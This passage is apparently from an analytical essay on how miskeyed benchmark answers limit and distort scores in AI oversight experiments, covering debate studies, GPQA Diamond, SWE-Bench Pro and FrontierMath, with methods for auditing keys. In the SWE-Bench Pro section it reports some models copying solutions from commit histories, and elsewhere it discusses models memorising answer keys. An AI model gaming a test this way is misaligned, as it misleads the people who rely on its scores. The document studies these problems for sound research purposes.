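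Khan and colleagues looked for the causes of all 161 wrong judgements by reading the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. None of their 13 categories of error covers faulty questions, but this is weaker evidence that the key is sound than it seems. In 67% of the errors in debates, the most common problem, the debater with the correct answer chose quotations poorly. In another 26%, quotations could hardly have demonstrated the answer. But "correct" here means correct according to the key. If the key is wrong, the debater assigned to its answer has no good quotations to choose from, and a reader who trusts the key could easily put the debate in either category. The voting test does not have this weakness.

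Khan and colleagues also give a figure of 92.5%, but it matches only by coincidence the ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated. Their figure is the score of a language-model judge that could read the whole story, so it reflects that model's reading mistakes as well as any errors in the answer key. Michael and colleagues estimated what a judge who made no mistakes would have scored on a different set of questions. Subtracting the human judges' 88% from 92.5% therefore would not show how far those judges were from the score of a judge who made no mistakes.

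When GPT-4-Turbo judged debates of up to six rounds, extra rounds did not improve its accuracy. Language-model judges of debates scored at most about 76% in the main comparison. A model with access to the story matched the key over 90% of the time, so wrong keys did not keep the debate judges from improving. Khan and colleagues suspect that debaters with the correct answer failed to find the best quotations.

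Human judges' scores also look fairly flat across the experiments in this project. Accuracy on finished debates stayed between 86% and 92% with different models, prompts and length limits. But most of the earlier experiments used 16 or 32 questions, and in a set of 16 a single swapped key lowers the ceiling by 6 points, so a range of that size could come from one question. The results still depended on the debaters' skill, since two weaker debaters produced lower accuracy than any of the GPT-4 experiments.

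The tie between finished and interactive debates calls for similar caution. Judges who could question the debaters scored no higher than those who only read a transcript, and Khan and colleagues conclude that interaction did not improve accuracy. The answer key left enough room above 88% for a difference to appear. But with roughly 240 judgements of each version, the experiment could have missed a true difference of 5 points either way. The gap between the protocols is even smaller after voting, because 95% and 98% differ by only one or two of the 47 questions.

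### Nine tasks with different kinds of key

Kenton and colleagues tested language-model judges on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. At a score of 80%, the standard error for a single task is 3.5 percentage points. Pooling several tasks reduces the error but averages ceilings that may differ a lot. If one of five tasks had a ceiling of 85% and the other four had ceilings of 100%, the average ceiling would be 97%. A judge that averaged 90% might then have no room to improve on the first task and plenty on the other four.

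The answer keys have very different origins. TruthfulQA contains questions chosen to draw false answers from people and models, and the right answer may depend on how literally one reads the wording. PrOntoQA is a synthetic test of logical reasoning whose wrong answers are altered versions of correct ones. Its keys are right unless the program that generates the test has a bug.

A synthetic task can therefore serve as a control. Suppose researchers read 12 of a judge's errors on a task written by people and 12 on a synthetic task. They trace 6 errors on the first task to ambiguous questions, and none on the second. The 95% intervals for these shares are 25% to 75% and 0% to 24%. The researchers could conclude that the human-written task has a problem that the synthetic one lacks, but they could estimate its size only roughly.

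Suppose the judge had scored 80% on the human-written task, or about 26 errors in 128 questions. If half of those errors came from ambiguous questions on which no judge could do better than guess, a perfect judge would also have missed about 13 questions. The ceiling would be about 90%, and half of the judge's errors would be unrelated to its ability. On the synthetic task, the same score would mean that all the errors were due to the judge.

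In some of the tasks Kenton and colleagues tested, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Debate scored lower on these tasks than the same judge did when reading the article. Both were scored against the same key, so errors in the key can't explain the gap. The tasks without an article don't allow this comparison. On those, debate had at most a small advantage over letting the judge answer alone, and the meaning of a tie depends on how high the scores are. Errors in the key might explain a tie at 90%, but a tie at 60% is evidence about debate.

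### Two debate studies from 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote their own answer key by hand. It covers 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on 10 scientific and technological topics that few members of the public know well. One topic is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. A judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

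Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is consistent with 38 and then 53 of 92 people answering correctly. With weighted group voting, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These scores are far below any plausible ceiling, since a perfect judge would score 57.6% only if the key had 42 of the 100 pairs reversed. Wrong keys could still make the benefit of debate look smaller than it was. If 5 pairs were reversed and the judges' errors were independent of errors in the key, the true gain would be about 18 points rather than 16.

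Among the language-model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, which fits 168 and then 179 correct judgements out of 198. If 10 in every 100 pairs were reversed, the ceiling would be 90%, so GPT-5.2's score could be close to it. The researchers ran each debate twice with the arguments in a different order, but this does not raise the ceiling, because a perfect judge would be marked wrong both times on a reversed pair. Experts could find out whether the score is near the ceiling by checking the 19 judgements marked wrong.

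The difference in starting points also complicates the comparison in the paper's title. The human judges had almost 60 points to gain, while GPT-5.2 had at most 15, or fewer if some answer keys are wrong. GPT-5.2 closed over a third of its gap to 100%, and the human judges closed just over a quarter of theirs. However, limited room for improvement cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debate, although that drop could be chance (p = 0.068).

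In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) chose tasks that a program can check because they found that many other benchmarks had unreliable labels or had become too easy. A strong model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In the answer key for 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, a solution is marked correct if it passes a set of tests, many of them written by a language model. For 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, it is marked correct if it exactly matches a hidden grid.

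Such a key can still be wrong. Tests may let a faulty program through or reject a sound one, and a puzzle may allow a second reasonable answer. The effect on the ceiling also differs from the earlier formulas, because Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. This measure calculates one score for solutions marked correct and another for those marked incorrect, and averages the two, so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. For each class, the score is

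F1 = 2 × (judge and key both choose the class) / (judge's total + key's total)

As an invented example, suppose 740 of 1,000 programs pass the tests and 260 fail. Thirty of the passing programs are really wrong, and 20 of the failing ones are really right. A perfect judge approves 730 programs, 710 of which pass, and rejects 270, of which 240 fail. The two F1 scores are

2 × 710/(730 + 740) = 0.966

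2 × 240/(270 + 260) = 0.906

and their average is 0.936, compared with an accuracy of 0.95. If 900 programs had passed and 100 failed, the same 50 wrong labels would have lowered the macro-F1 ceiling to 0.867. The rarer class counts for half of the average, so a few wrong labels there do a lot of damage.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, so the consultancy scores for those three were well below the maximum possible with the answer key. Debate made no significant difference on the other two pairings. A ceiling is unlikely to explain this, because both used the same programming problems and tests as one of the pairings that improved. Elasky and colleagues attribute the null results to critics that were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and to judges that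 repeated the critic's claims without checking them.

The types of error are some further evidence that few faulty programs passed the tests. If many had, a good critic would have pointed out real bugs, the judge would have rejected those programs, and the rejections would have counted as wrongful under the answer key. But on the three pairings that improved, debate reduced wrongful approvals by 7 to 10 points while wrongful rejections stayed roughly level.

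## How to read a score above the estimated ceiling

Overseers sometimes score higher than the figure calculated for a perfect overseer. Suppose auditors check 200 questions from a large pool and find 16 wrong keys, which puts the ceiling at 92%. An overseer then answers another 200 questions from the pool and scores 97%. The gap of 5 points is a little over two standard errors, so it needs an explanation. There are four main candidates:

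- The ceiling estimate was too low, for example because the auditors rejected some keys that were right.
- The overseer's 200 questions happened to include few miskeyed items.
- The overseer worked out what the question writer meant, mistakes included, and answered accordingly.
- The overseer had seen the key.

The overseer may be right 97% of the time if the ceiling estimate was too low or unusually few of the questions had wrong keys. If the overseer predicted or remembered wrong keys, some of its points came from wrong answers that matched the key.

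### Measuring the match rate on wrong keys

The match rate on miskeyed items, m, distinguishes an accurate overseer from one that reproduces the key's mistakes. To measure it, experts check the keys of all 200 questions without seeing the overseer's answers. The overseer disagreed with the key on only 6 questions. If the experts find 16 wrong keys, the overseer must have matched at least 10 of them, so m is at least 62.5%. If they find 5 wrong keys and the overseer disagreed with all 5, m is 0 and the overseer answered almost every question correctly.

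When m is low, a second team can recheck the 16 keys that the first auditors rejected. If only 5 of those rejections hold up, the ceiling should have been 97.5%. If all 16 hold up, the overseer's sample probably had unusually few wrong keys, although at a pool error rate of 8%, a random sample of 200 questions would contain 5 or fewer only about once in 1,000 draws.

When m is high, the kind of mistake in the key helps show whether the overseer predicted the mistake or had seen the key. A well-read overseer can guess that a question writer believes a popular myth. Nobody can predict copying slips, so an overseer that keeps matching them has probably seen the key.

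MMLU's virology questions, many of them probably miskeyed through a conversion error, allow a rough check of whether a model has learned wrong keys. GPT-4 Turbo scored 60% on all 100 sampled questions and 93% on the 43 sound ones, so it matched the answer key on about 20 of the 57 faulty ones, or 35%. Blind guessing would match about 25%, and some of the faulty questions were only unclear rather than miskeyed, so there is little sign that the model had learned the wrong keys.

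Researchers can also write new, unpublished questions that contain the same kinds of mistake. An overseer that understands the writers will still match the wrong keys, unlike one that only remembers the old key. Michael and colleagues warn that a language-model judge may have read their science-fiction stories in training, since the texts are in the public domain. Knowing the stories would raise the judge's true accuracy but would not help it match a wrong key.

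An audit of failed questions can't measure m, so the sample has to include questions that the overseer got "right". *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve language models on medical questions, includes such an audit. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys to 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models missed and a random 60 that all twelve got right. It judged each key without access to the question's group or any model's answer. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined all 136 objections and upheld 125 of them.

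Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had tied at 86.83%, but Flash rose to 89.87% and Pro to 89.56%, so Pro had matched slightly more of the suspect keys. The audit's weakness is that a language model did the checking, and it may share false beliefs with the models under test.

Estimates of m are usually imprecise because most sets contain few miskeyed items. For example, 10 matches on 16 miskeyed items give a 95% interval for m of 39% to 82%.

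A blind guess often matches a wrong key when there are only two or four options, but almost never when the overseer has to write its own answer. A written answer that repeats an unusual mistake in the key is strong evidence of prediction or memory. Such matches were uncommon in the physics tests that experts re-graded for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* On physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 47% before the audit and 79% after it. A rise that large is possible only if the model had been marked wrong on most of the questions that the audit removed or re-graded.

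### Predicting the writer's mistakes

In his post for NYU, Rein argues that a score increase above the ceiling mostly shows that a model has become better at anticipating question writers' mistakes. He assumes that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the key on the faulty ones. A model that already answers every sound question correctly can gain points only by giving the keyed answer to faulty ones. Rein considers anticipating these mistakes an interesting skill in its own right, and thinks that scores above the ceiling can still show that one model is better than another.

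This argument depends on how accurately the ceiling is estimated. Rein's estimate probably counts some of the experts' own mistakes as wrong keys, and a model that avoids those mistakes will score above the ceiling just by answering correctly. Rein allows for this for GPQA's diamond set, where he thinks scores above 74% still measure scientific ability.

His main example is the faulty physics question about Kraus operators. Experts could still reach the keyed answer, and one explained that a solver could eliminate the other options by checking two mathematical conditions. But the keyed answer was also correct, so a model that picks it has not reproduced a mistake. The example fits the explanation that the ceiling was too low better than the explanation that the model predicts errors. In a clear case of prediction, the overseer would choose a keyed answer that is wrong.

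Some oversight experiments encourage overseers to do this. Michael and colleagues asked judges for the answer the question writer had marked, and showed it to them after each debate. They wanted judges to learn from their mistakes quickly, because they could collect only a limited number of debates. Each participant could judge only one question per story, so nobody saw the answer to a question they would judge later. But judges could still learn the habits of QuALITY's question writers. Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the keyed answers, but there was little sign that participants learned from them.

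Michael and colleagues point out that the rule would not apply to a debate system that answers real users. The right reading of a user's ambiguous question depends on that person's situation and reasons for asking, and there is no separate question writer whose intentions matter. A judge who scores well by guessing what the question writer meant may therefore do worse in practice than in the experiment.

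Researchers could measure the effect by changing the form to ask judges for two answers, the one they believe is true and the one they think the writer marked. The first gives a cleaner measure of accuracy, and questions where the two differ are good candidates for a key audit.

### Thirty-six debates without a recorded error

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges matched the answer key in all 36 of their debates, which may be a sign that the estimated ceiling of 92.5% was too low. If that ceiling were right, perfect judges would match the key in all 36 debates only about 6% of the time (0.925³⁶). But this calculation treats the two judges as if they had been chosen before the experiment, when they are of interest only because their records turned out to be perfect.

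Suppose that eight judges each judged 18 debates and that four of them were perfect. Under a 92.5% ceiling, a perfect judge has a 25% chance of matching the key all 18 times. The chance that two perfect judges chosen in advance both do so is about 6%, but the chance that at least two of the four do is about 25%. These numbers are invented, though the top half of the real judges did all score at least 90%. Two such records can therefore be a fairly ordinary result when the judges are chosen afterwards for having the best records.

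The judges may also have done better than chance on ambiguous questions. Debaters rated 10% of the marked answers as totally ambiguous and 3% as wrong. The next table shows how the chance of 36 matches changes if perfect judges often identify the writer's intended answer on the ambiguous questions but never match a wrong key.

| How often judges find the intended answer on ambiguous questions | Expected score | Chance of 36 matches in 36 debates |
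|---|---|---|
| About half the time (the researchers' estimate) | 92.5% | 6% |
| 80% of the time | 95% | 16% |
| Always | 97% | 33% |

A sample with no flawed questions is a less likely explanation. If 13% of marked answers are ambiguous or wrong, 36 debates should include four or five of them, and the chance of including none is less than 1%. The judges therefore probably matched the key on several questions that the debaters had doubts about. The debaters' ratings for those 36 debates would show whether they did. If the debaters were confident of every marked answer, the judges had an easy set. If they doubted five, the judges must have guessed well, correctly inferred what the question writers intended, or seen that the debaters' doubts were misplaced.

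Even without the selection problem, 36 matches in 36 debates give a 95% interval of 90% to 100%. The result therefore can't rule out a ceiling of 92.5%, though it fits better with one of 95% or more.

### The highest error rate that a score allows

A high score also limits how many keys can be wrong. The general formula is s = (1 − e)g + em. Clean accuracy, g, can't exceed 1, so

s ≤ (1 − e) + em = 1 − e(1 − m)

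Solving for the key error rate gives

e ≤ (1 − s)/(1 − m)

The bound holds for any m below 1. If an overseer scores 96% and never matches a wrong key, at most 4% of the keys are wrong. If it matches half of the wrong keys, the limit is 8%, and if it matches 90% of them, the limit is 40%. An overseer that has memorised every key has m = 1, and its score gives no information about how many keys are wrong.

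This is only an upper limit, because the overseer's own mistakes may account for some of the missing points. With g = 0.98 and m = 0, a score of 96% means that about 2% of the keys are wrong.

The same inequality can be turned round to find the lowest match rate that would reconcile a score with a suspected error rate:

m ≥ 1 − (1 − s)/e

In the opening example, with e = 0.08 and s = 0.97, it gives 1 − 0.03/0.08, or 63%, as before.

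### GPQA Diamond

GPQA's diamond set has 198 questions, and the best language models now match the key on nearly all of them. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a table of results last updated on 1 September 2026, has Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place with 95.45%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%. The bound on wrong keys has tightened as models have improved. (The first three scores below come from Vals AI and the last from Artificial Analysis.)

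| Model | Score | Highest e if m = 0 | Highest e if m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 50.3% | 49.7% | 99.5% |
| o3 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 3.7% | 7.4% |

If 26% of the keys in the diamond set were wrong, which is the highest figure in Rein's range, GPT-6 Astra would have to match at least 86% of those wrong keys to score 96.3%. It could do that only if it had learned the answer key or if the mistakes were extremely easy to predict.

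One result is weak evidence against memorisation. *VeRA* (2026), which rewrites test questions automatically, produced 871 variants of the 198 questions. A model that had only memorised the original answers should do worse on the variants, but sixteen models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants. Individual scores moved in both directions, with GPT-5.1 falling from 86.4% to 84.5% and Kimi K2 Thinking rising from 79.9% to 83.4%. However, language models validated the new answers, the variants are still multiple-choice, and a rewritten question may inherit the original's mistake. The researchers also chose not to use this comparison as a test of familiarity. No model in the comparison scored above 87% on the originals, so it doesn't cover the models that now score 96%.

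The 7 diamond questions that specialists disputed for Recchia and colleagues offer an easy way to estimate m. For several of them, one of the original GPQA validators had also doubted the answer, which makes the objections more credible. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score corresponds to 9 misses. If 7 of those were on the disputed questions, it matched the key on 189 of the other 191, or 99%. If it instead matched all 7 disputed keys, it matched only 182 of the other 191, or 95%, and either the specialists were wrong or the model was reproducing the writers' mistakes.

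Researchers can also look for questions on which strong models agree on an answer that the key doesn't mark as correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a statistical method from exam research that compares each question's results with the general ability of the models that answered it. It flagged 6 of the 165 diamond questions it covered. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models converged on the same answer, which was not the one in the key. In one genomics question about common causes of hidden errors, the key lists two of four causes and the leading alternative adds a third.

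When models agree on an option the key doesn't mark as correct, the key may be wrong, or the question may contain a trap that catches even good models, as GPQA's writers intended for non-experts. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) treats such agreement as a reason to review the key, not as proof of an error. All seven of its model runs agreed on the same unmarked option for two GPQA Diamond questions. The researchers checked three Diamond questions by hand, including one of those two. They found independent support for a wrong key on that one. Of the others, one was ambiguous and one listed the same wrong option twice.

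The medical audit in *From Small to Large* gives a larger sample. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models gave the same answer. The reviewers rejected the key for 59 of those, and on 45 the second reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer. Agreement among models therefore identifies wrong keys fairly often, at least as judged by another model, but counting every such case as a wrong key would overestimate e.

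The top scores, the specialists' objections and the flagged questions are all consistent with a few per cent of the key's answers being wrong. The scores are near 96% mainly because the models can answer the questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", Vals AI no longer runs the diamond set on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among its legacy evaluations. GPQA can still be used in oversight experiments whose judges are much weaker than these models.

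Differences in score between the leading models mean little, because one percentage point is about two questions and seven are in dispute. Epoch AI gives a standard error of 2.6 points for its own run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84.8%. That error describes how the model might do on other questions of the same kind, so it doesn't loosen the bound on e, which concerns only these 198 questions.

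### SWE-Bench Pro

On the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, the best score appears to be well above the ceiling. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If every broken task rejected every right solution, a perfect programmer would pass only about 70%, yet the best model passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks.

But a broken task can reject right solutions, accept wrong ones, or do both. OpenAI's reviewers found four main kinds of fault.

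| Fault | What happens to a right solution | Effect on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | It fails unless it happens to use the expected details | Lowers it |
| Underspecified description | It fails unless the programmer guesses an unstated requirement | Lowers it |
| Misleading description | It usually fails if it follows the description | Lowers it |
| Tests that check too little | It passes, and so may an incomplete one | None |

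An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while software engineers judged 249 to be broken. Tests that check too little were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks (about 30) in the agents' review and 9.4% (about 69) in the engineers' review. The remaining broken tasks, 170 in the agents' review and 180 in the engineers', may reject correct solutions. If they always did so, the ceiling would be about 77% based on the agents' review or 75% based on the engineers'.

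The best score is still higher than that. The model failed about 144 tasks. Even if all of those were faulty tasks, it passed at least 26 faulty tasks if there are 170, or 36 if there are 180, which is a match rate of at least 15% to 20%.

Such a rate doesn't require foreknowledge. A right solution can pass an overly strict test by luck, or because the programmer followed naming habits visible in the surrounding code. If half of all right solutions passed the strict tests and met the unstated requirements, the ceiling would be about 88%, and a score of 80.3% would be below it. The assumption that every such task rejects every right solution may have been wrong.

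Some models, however, had access to the answer key. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. To measure how much this copying affects scores, researchers can remove the histories, rerun the models and compare the pass rates on the tasks with overly strict tests. They can also look for passing solutions that use a function name that appears in neither the task description nor the code the model was given.

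A few tasks are especially useful for this purpose because only a wrong solution can pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, describes one from a program called flipt. The task involves checking that a value is not in a list. The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the check should return "true", but the test expects "false". The project's developers had made this mistake and later corrected it, but the benchmark kept the old test. A model that passes this task has reproduced the developers' bug, and researchers should look at how it did so.

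The most common fault in that audit was tests that check too little. In one task, the program was supposed to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. OpenAI's reviewers found this fault much less often, probably because their filter used records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few failures. Lenient tests don't change the ceiling, but they raise the scores of models that submit incomplete work, so part of the 80.3% may come from solutions that don't do what the task required.

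A commenter on the post, who had audited the whole set, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That gives a ceiling between 76% and 85%, and the best score is in the middle of that range.

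## How to correct the key and report the result

Once researchers know that some of their keys are wrong, they have to decide which items to recheck, what to do with the faulty ones and which score to publish. Each choice can move the result by several points, so they should settle the rules before anyone sees the scores. A sound correction has five steps:

1. Write down which items the auditors will check, what counts as a fault and what will happen to each kind of faulty item.
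2. Give the auditors the questions without the key, and hide which overseer and which protocol produced each answer.
3. Have them check every item on which any overseer disagreed with the key, plus a random sample of the rest. If the set is small, check all of it.
4. Correct the key, drop the item or mark it as ambiguous, as the written rules require.
5. Rescore every condition on the same items with the same corrected key.

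### Auditing only the disagreements

Rechecking only the items that the overseer got "wrong" can overstate its accuracy. Suppose 10 of 100 items are miskeyed. An overseer is right on 81 of the 90 correctly keyed items and on 7 of the 10 miskeyed ones, and gives the key's wrong answer on the other 3. Its true accuracy is 88%, but this recheck would give 91%, because those 3 items would still count as correct.

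The overseer disagrees with the key on 16 items. Experts check those 16 and correct the 7 wrong keys they find, which raises the score from 84% to 91%. The new score is 3 points too high because nobody rechecks the 84 items on which the overseer agreed with the key, and on 3 of those the overseer's wrong answer matches a wrong key.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original key | (81 + 3)/100 | 84% |
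| Audit of disagreements only | (81 + 3 + 7)/100 | 91% |
| Full audit, keys corrected | (81 + 7)/100 | 88% |
| Full audit, miskeyed items dropped | 81/90 | 90% |

A one-sided audit that corrects every wrong key it finds still overstates true accuracy by e × m, here 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03, because the model keeps credit for answers that match a wrong key. Such an audit can raise a score but never lower it. Lenient scoring of image classifiers had the same flaw.

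A one-sided audit can also hide a real difference. Another overseer might be right on the same 81 good items but on only 2 of the miskeyed ones, giving the keyed answer on the other 8. Its true accuracy would be 83%, but it would also score 91% under the one-sided audit.

If researchers audit only one protocol's errors, they can make two equally accurate protocols look different. Suppose debate and consultancy judges both perform like the first overseer. A team that rechecks only the debate judgments marked wrong will report 91% accuracy for debate and 84% for consultancy.

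Pooling the disputed items from all overseers reduces the problem, because one judge may dispute a wrong key that another judge matched. The random sample is meant to catch wrong keys that nobody disputed. In the example, checking the other 84 items would cost about $2,100, at the rate of about $25 per check paid for GPQA. Checking a random 28 of them would find one of the 3 remaining wrong keys on average. Finding one would show that undisputed wrong keys exist, but it wouldn't be enough to estimate their number well.

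### Keeping the auditors blind

Auditors should not know which protocol produced an answer, because they may give answers from the favoured protocol the benefit of the doubt. Researchers should also mix the disputed items with the randomly chosen ones, so that auditors don't know which items are in dispute.

An AI system that competes in the experiment is a poor sole auditor because it tends to flag keys that differ from its own answers. It can still help find suspicious items if people check the items it flags and a sample of those it passes.

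The written rules also protect against selective reporting. The two full audits in the table give 88% and 90%. Both figures are legitimate, but a team that has seen them can pick the one it prefers. In the study of mislabelled images, Guo fixed the filters and baselines before reading the results for new classifiers, and labelled later additions as follow-up analyses. Oversight researchers can do the same with their audit rules.

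### Correcting, dropping or marking an item

If the right answer is among the options, researchers can correct the key and rescore the answers they already have. This works in debate because a debater argued for each option. But the debater recorded as dishonest on that item was actually the honest one, so researchers also have to correct any count of how often honest debaters won. In consultancy, a consultant assigned to the "wrong" answer actually argued for the right one, so the share of honest consultants may no longer be exactly half.

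If no option is right or the question's premise is false, researchers should drop the item from every condition. If two options are equally defensible, they can mark the item as ambiguous and leave it out of the main score. Accepting both answers in a two-option set would give every judge a point regardless of which answer it chose.

Changing the question itself takes more work. Judges' answers to the old wording can't be reused, so researchers must collect new answers and, in a debate experiment, new debates.

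Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, cleaned a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician read every problem twice and added missing information where possible. The team edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as unsuitable for checking against a fixed answer, most of which asked for a proof or an estimate, or relied on an image. They released both the full set, including the tagged problems, and a filtered set of 4,181, so other researchers can see what they left out.

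That reading focused on the problem statements and did not check the reference answers. Ballon and colleagues found errors it had missed when they used two language models to grade GPT-5's answers. The graders disagreed on 338 answers, and mathematicians examined 100 of these. The dataset was at fault in 14 cases, with 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and 3 badly posed problems. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer listed four pairs but omitted 9 and 2, which work because mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, or 5 × 17. GPT-5 had given a complete answer, but the more accurate grader marked it wrong because its instructions were to trust the reference.

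### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, built with more than 60 mathematicians. It originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. Models submit a short program that returns an answer, and a grading program checks that answer.

According to the systems-analysis.ru encyclopedia article *FrontierMath*, a second review of 35 early problems found 2 wrong answers and 6 cases of missing assumptions. If these faults were in 8 different problems, the fault rate was 23%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 39%.

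Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) used much lower figures. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, had first estimated 7%, and assumed 10% as a precaution. But the 2% included only errors that someone had noticed, so it doesn't set an upper limit on the true error rate.

The low error figure affected how Epoch AI interpreted a plateau in the models' results. GPT-5 solved 29% of the Tiers 1–3 problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs, with smaller gains each time the number of runs doubled. All the models together had solved 165 of 290 problems at least once. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Epoch AI estimated that repeated runs would never take the models past 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that the models probably could not solve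 the remaining 20%.

Wrong keys could have produced much of this plateau, since more attempts won't help a model match a wrong answer. The later audit found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, about as many as the 125 that no model had solved. The two groups may not overlap closely, because a model can sometimes solve a problem despite a fault in it.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded two smaller repairs. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI regraded the models' old answers. Another had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI reran that problem for every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. Leaving out the weaker models saved money, but one problem was worth 2 points. An oversight experiment with only a few conditions should rerun the problem in all of them. Epoch AI also corrected the wording of a public sample problem.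 Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but the writer had meant to ask a different one.

By May, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags, but *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that updated scores would wait for a thorough human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the result, released on 12 June 2026:

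| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 faulty problems are 42% of the original set, more than four times the rate that Epoch AI had assumed to be safe.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". The changelog gives the number of corrections but not their kinds, though the 2025 article reported ambiguous problem statements and errors in the answer key and the grading programs. In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, the blogger abvx mentions lost minus signs, answers that were off by one and correct solutions copied wrongly into the grading code. These examples are plausible, but the post cites no source for them.

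Epoch AI reported higher scores across the board and similar rankings. Measuring the size of the increase requires comparing the same model on both versions. The Tier 4 scores below cover the private problems, 48 in the old version and 41 in the new one.

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 problems) | 19.5% (8) |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17) | 72.5% (29 or 30) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% (19) | 78.0% (32) |
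| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% (23) | 75.6% (31) |

GPT-5 Pro's old score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Its new score and GPT-5.5 Pro's old score come from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a collection of published results. The other scores come from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a firm that sells AI services, so those scores deserve some caution. Most of the problem counts in brackets follow from the percentages.

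Digital Applied attributes GPT-5.5's rise to answers that the model "had right all along", but corrections can't explain all of it. GPT-5.5 Pro went from 19 solved problems to 32 in this tier, a gain of 13, and Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems there. At least one of the new successes must have another cause, such as luck in a new run or different settings. LLM Reference does not record who ran the earlier test.

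Removing problems also raises percentages. If none of GPT-5.5 Pro's 19 solved problems were among the 7 removed, its score would have risen from 39.6% to 46.3% without it solving any more problems. For GPT-5 Pro, chance could explain the whole increase. Two runs on the old version each solved a different set of 6 problems, and it had already gained one more in the January regrading.

The rankings in this group mostly held. Only GPT-5.5 Pro and the AI co-mathematician changed places, and they are one problem apart on the new version. The co-mathematician had also run without the usual compute limit on the old version. The gaps between models changed much more. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5 Pro grew from about 23 points to 53, probably because a stronger model loses more right answers to faulty keys. Oversight researchers usually want to know how much one protocol improves on another, so a stable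 ranking would be of little use to them.

GPT-6.1 Sol later scored 100% on the private Tier 4 problems, according to Epoch AI data listed by LLM Reference. The answers are very hard to guess, so few wrong keys can remain unless the model had learned the wrong answers. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the old version, but Epoch AI held back the other 20, so a perfect score on those is good evidence that their keys are correct.

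### Synthetic tasks and retired tests

Researchers can avoid most wrong keys by generating questions whose answers they know by construction. A program that picks two numbers and generates a question about their product can compute the right answer at the same time. Logic puzzles such as PrOntoQA work in a similar way. A bug in the generator could spoil every question of one type, but fixing the bug would correct them all.

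However, these tasks may not resemble the work that people will need to oversee. Recchia and colleagues call them arguably unrepresentative and warn that success on tasks that need no specialist knowledge may not carry over to harder ones. For example, a judge who can follow a debate about multiplication may not be able to follow one about a drug interaction.

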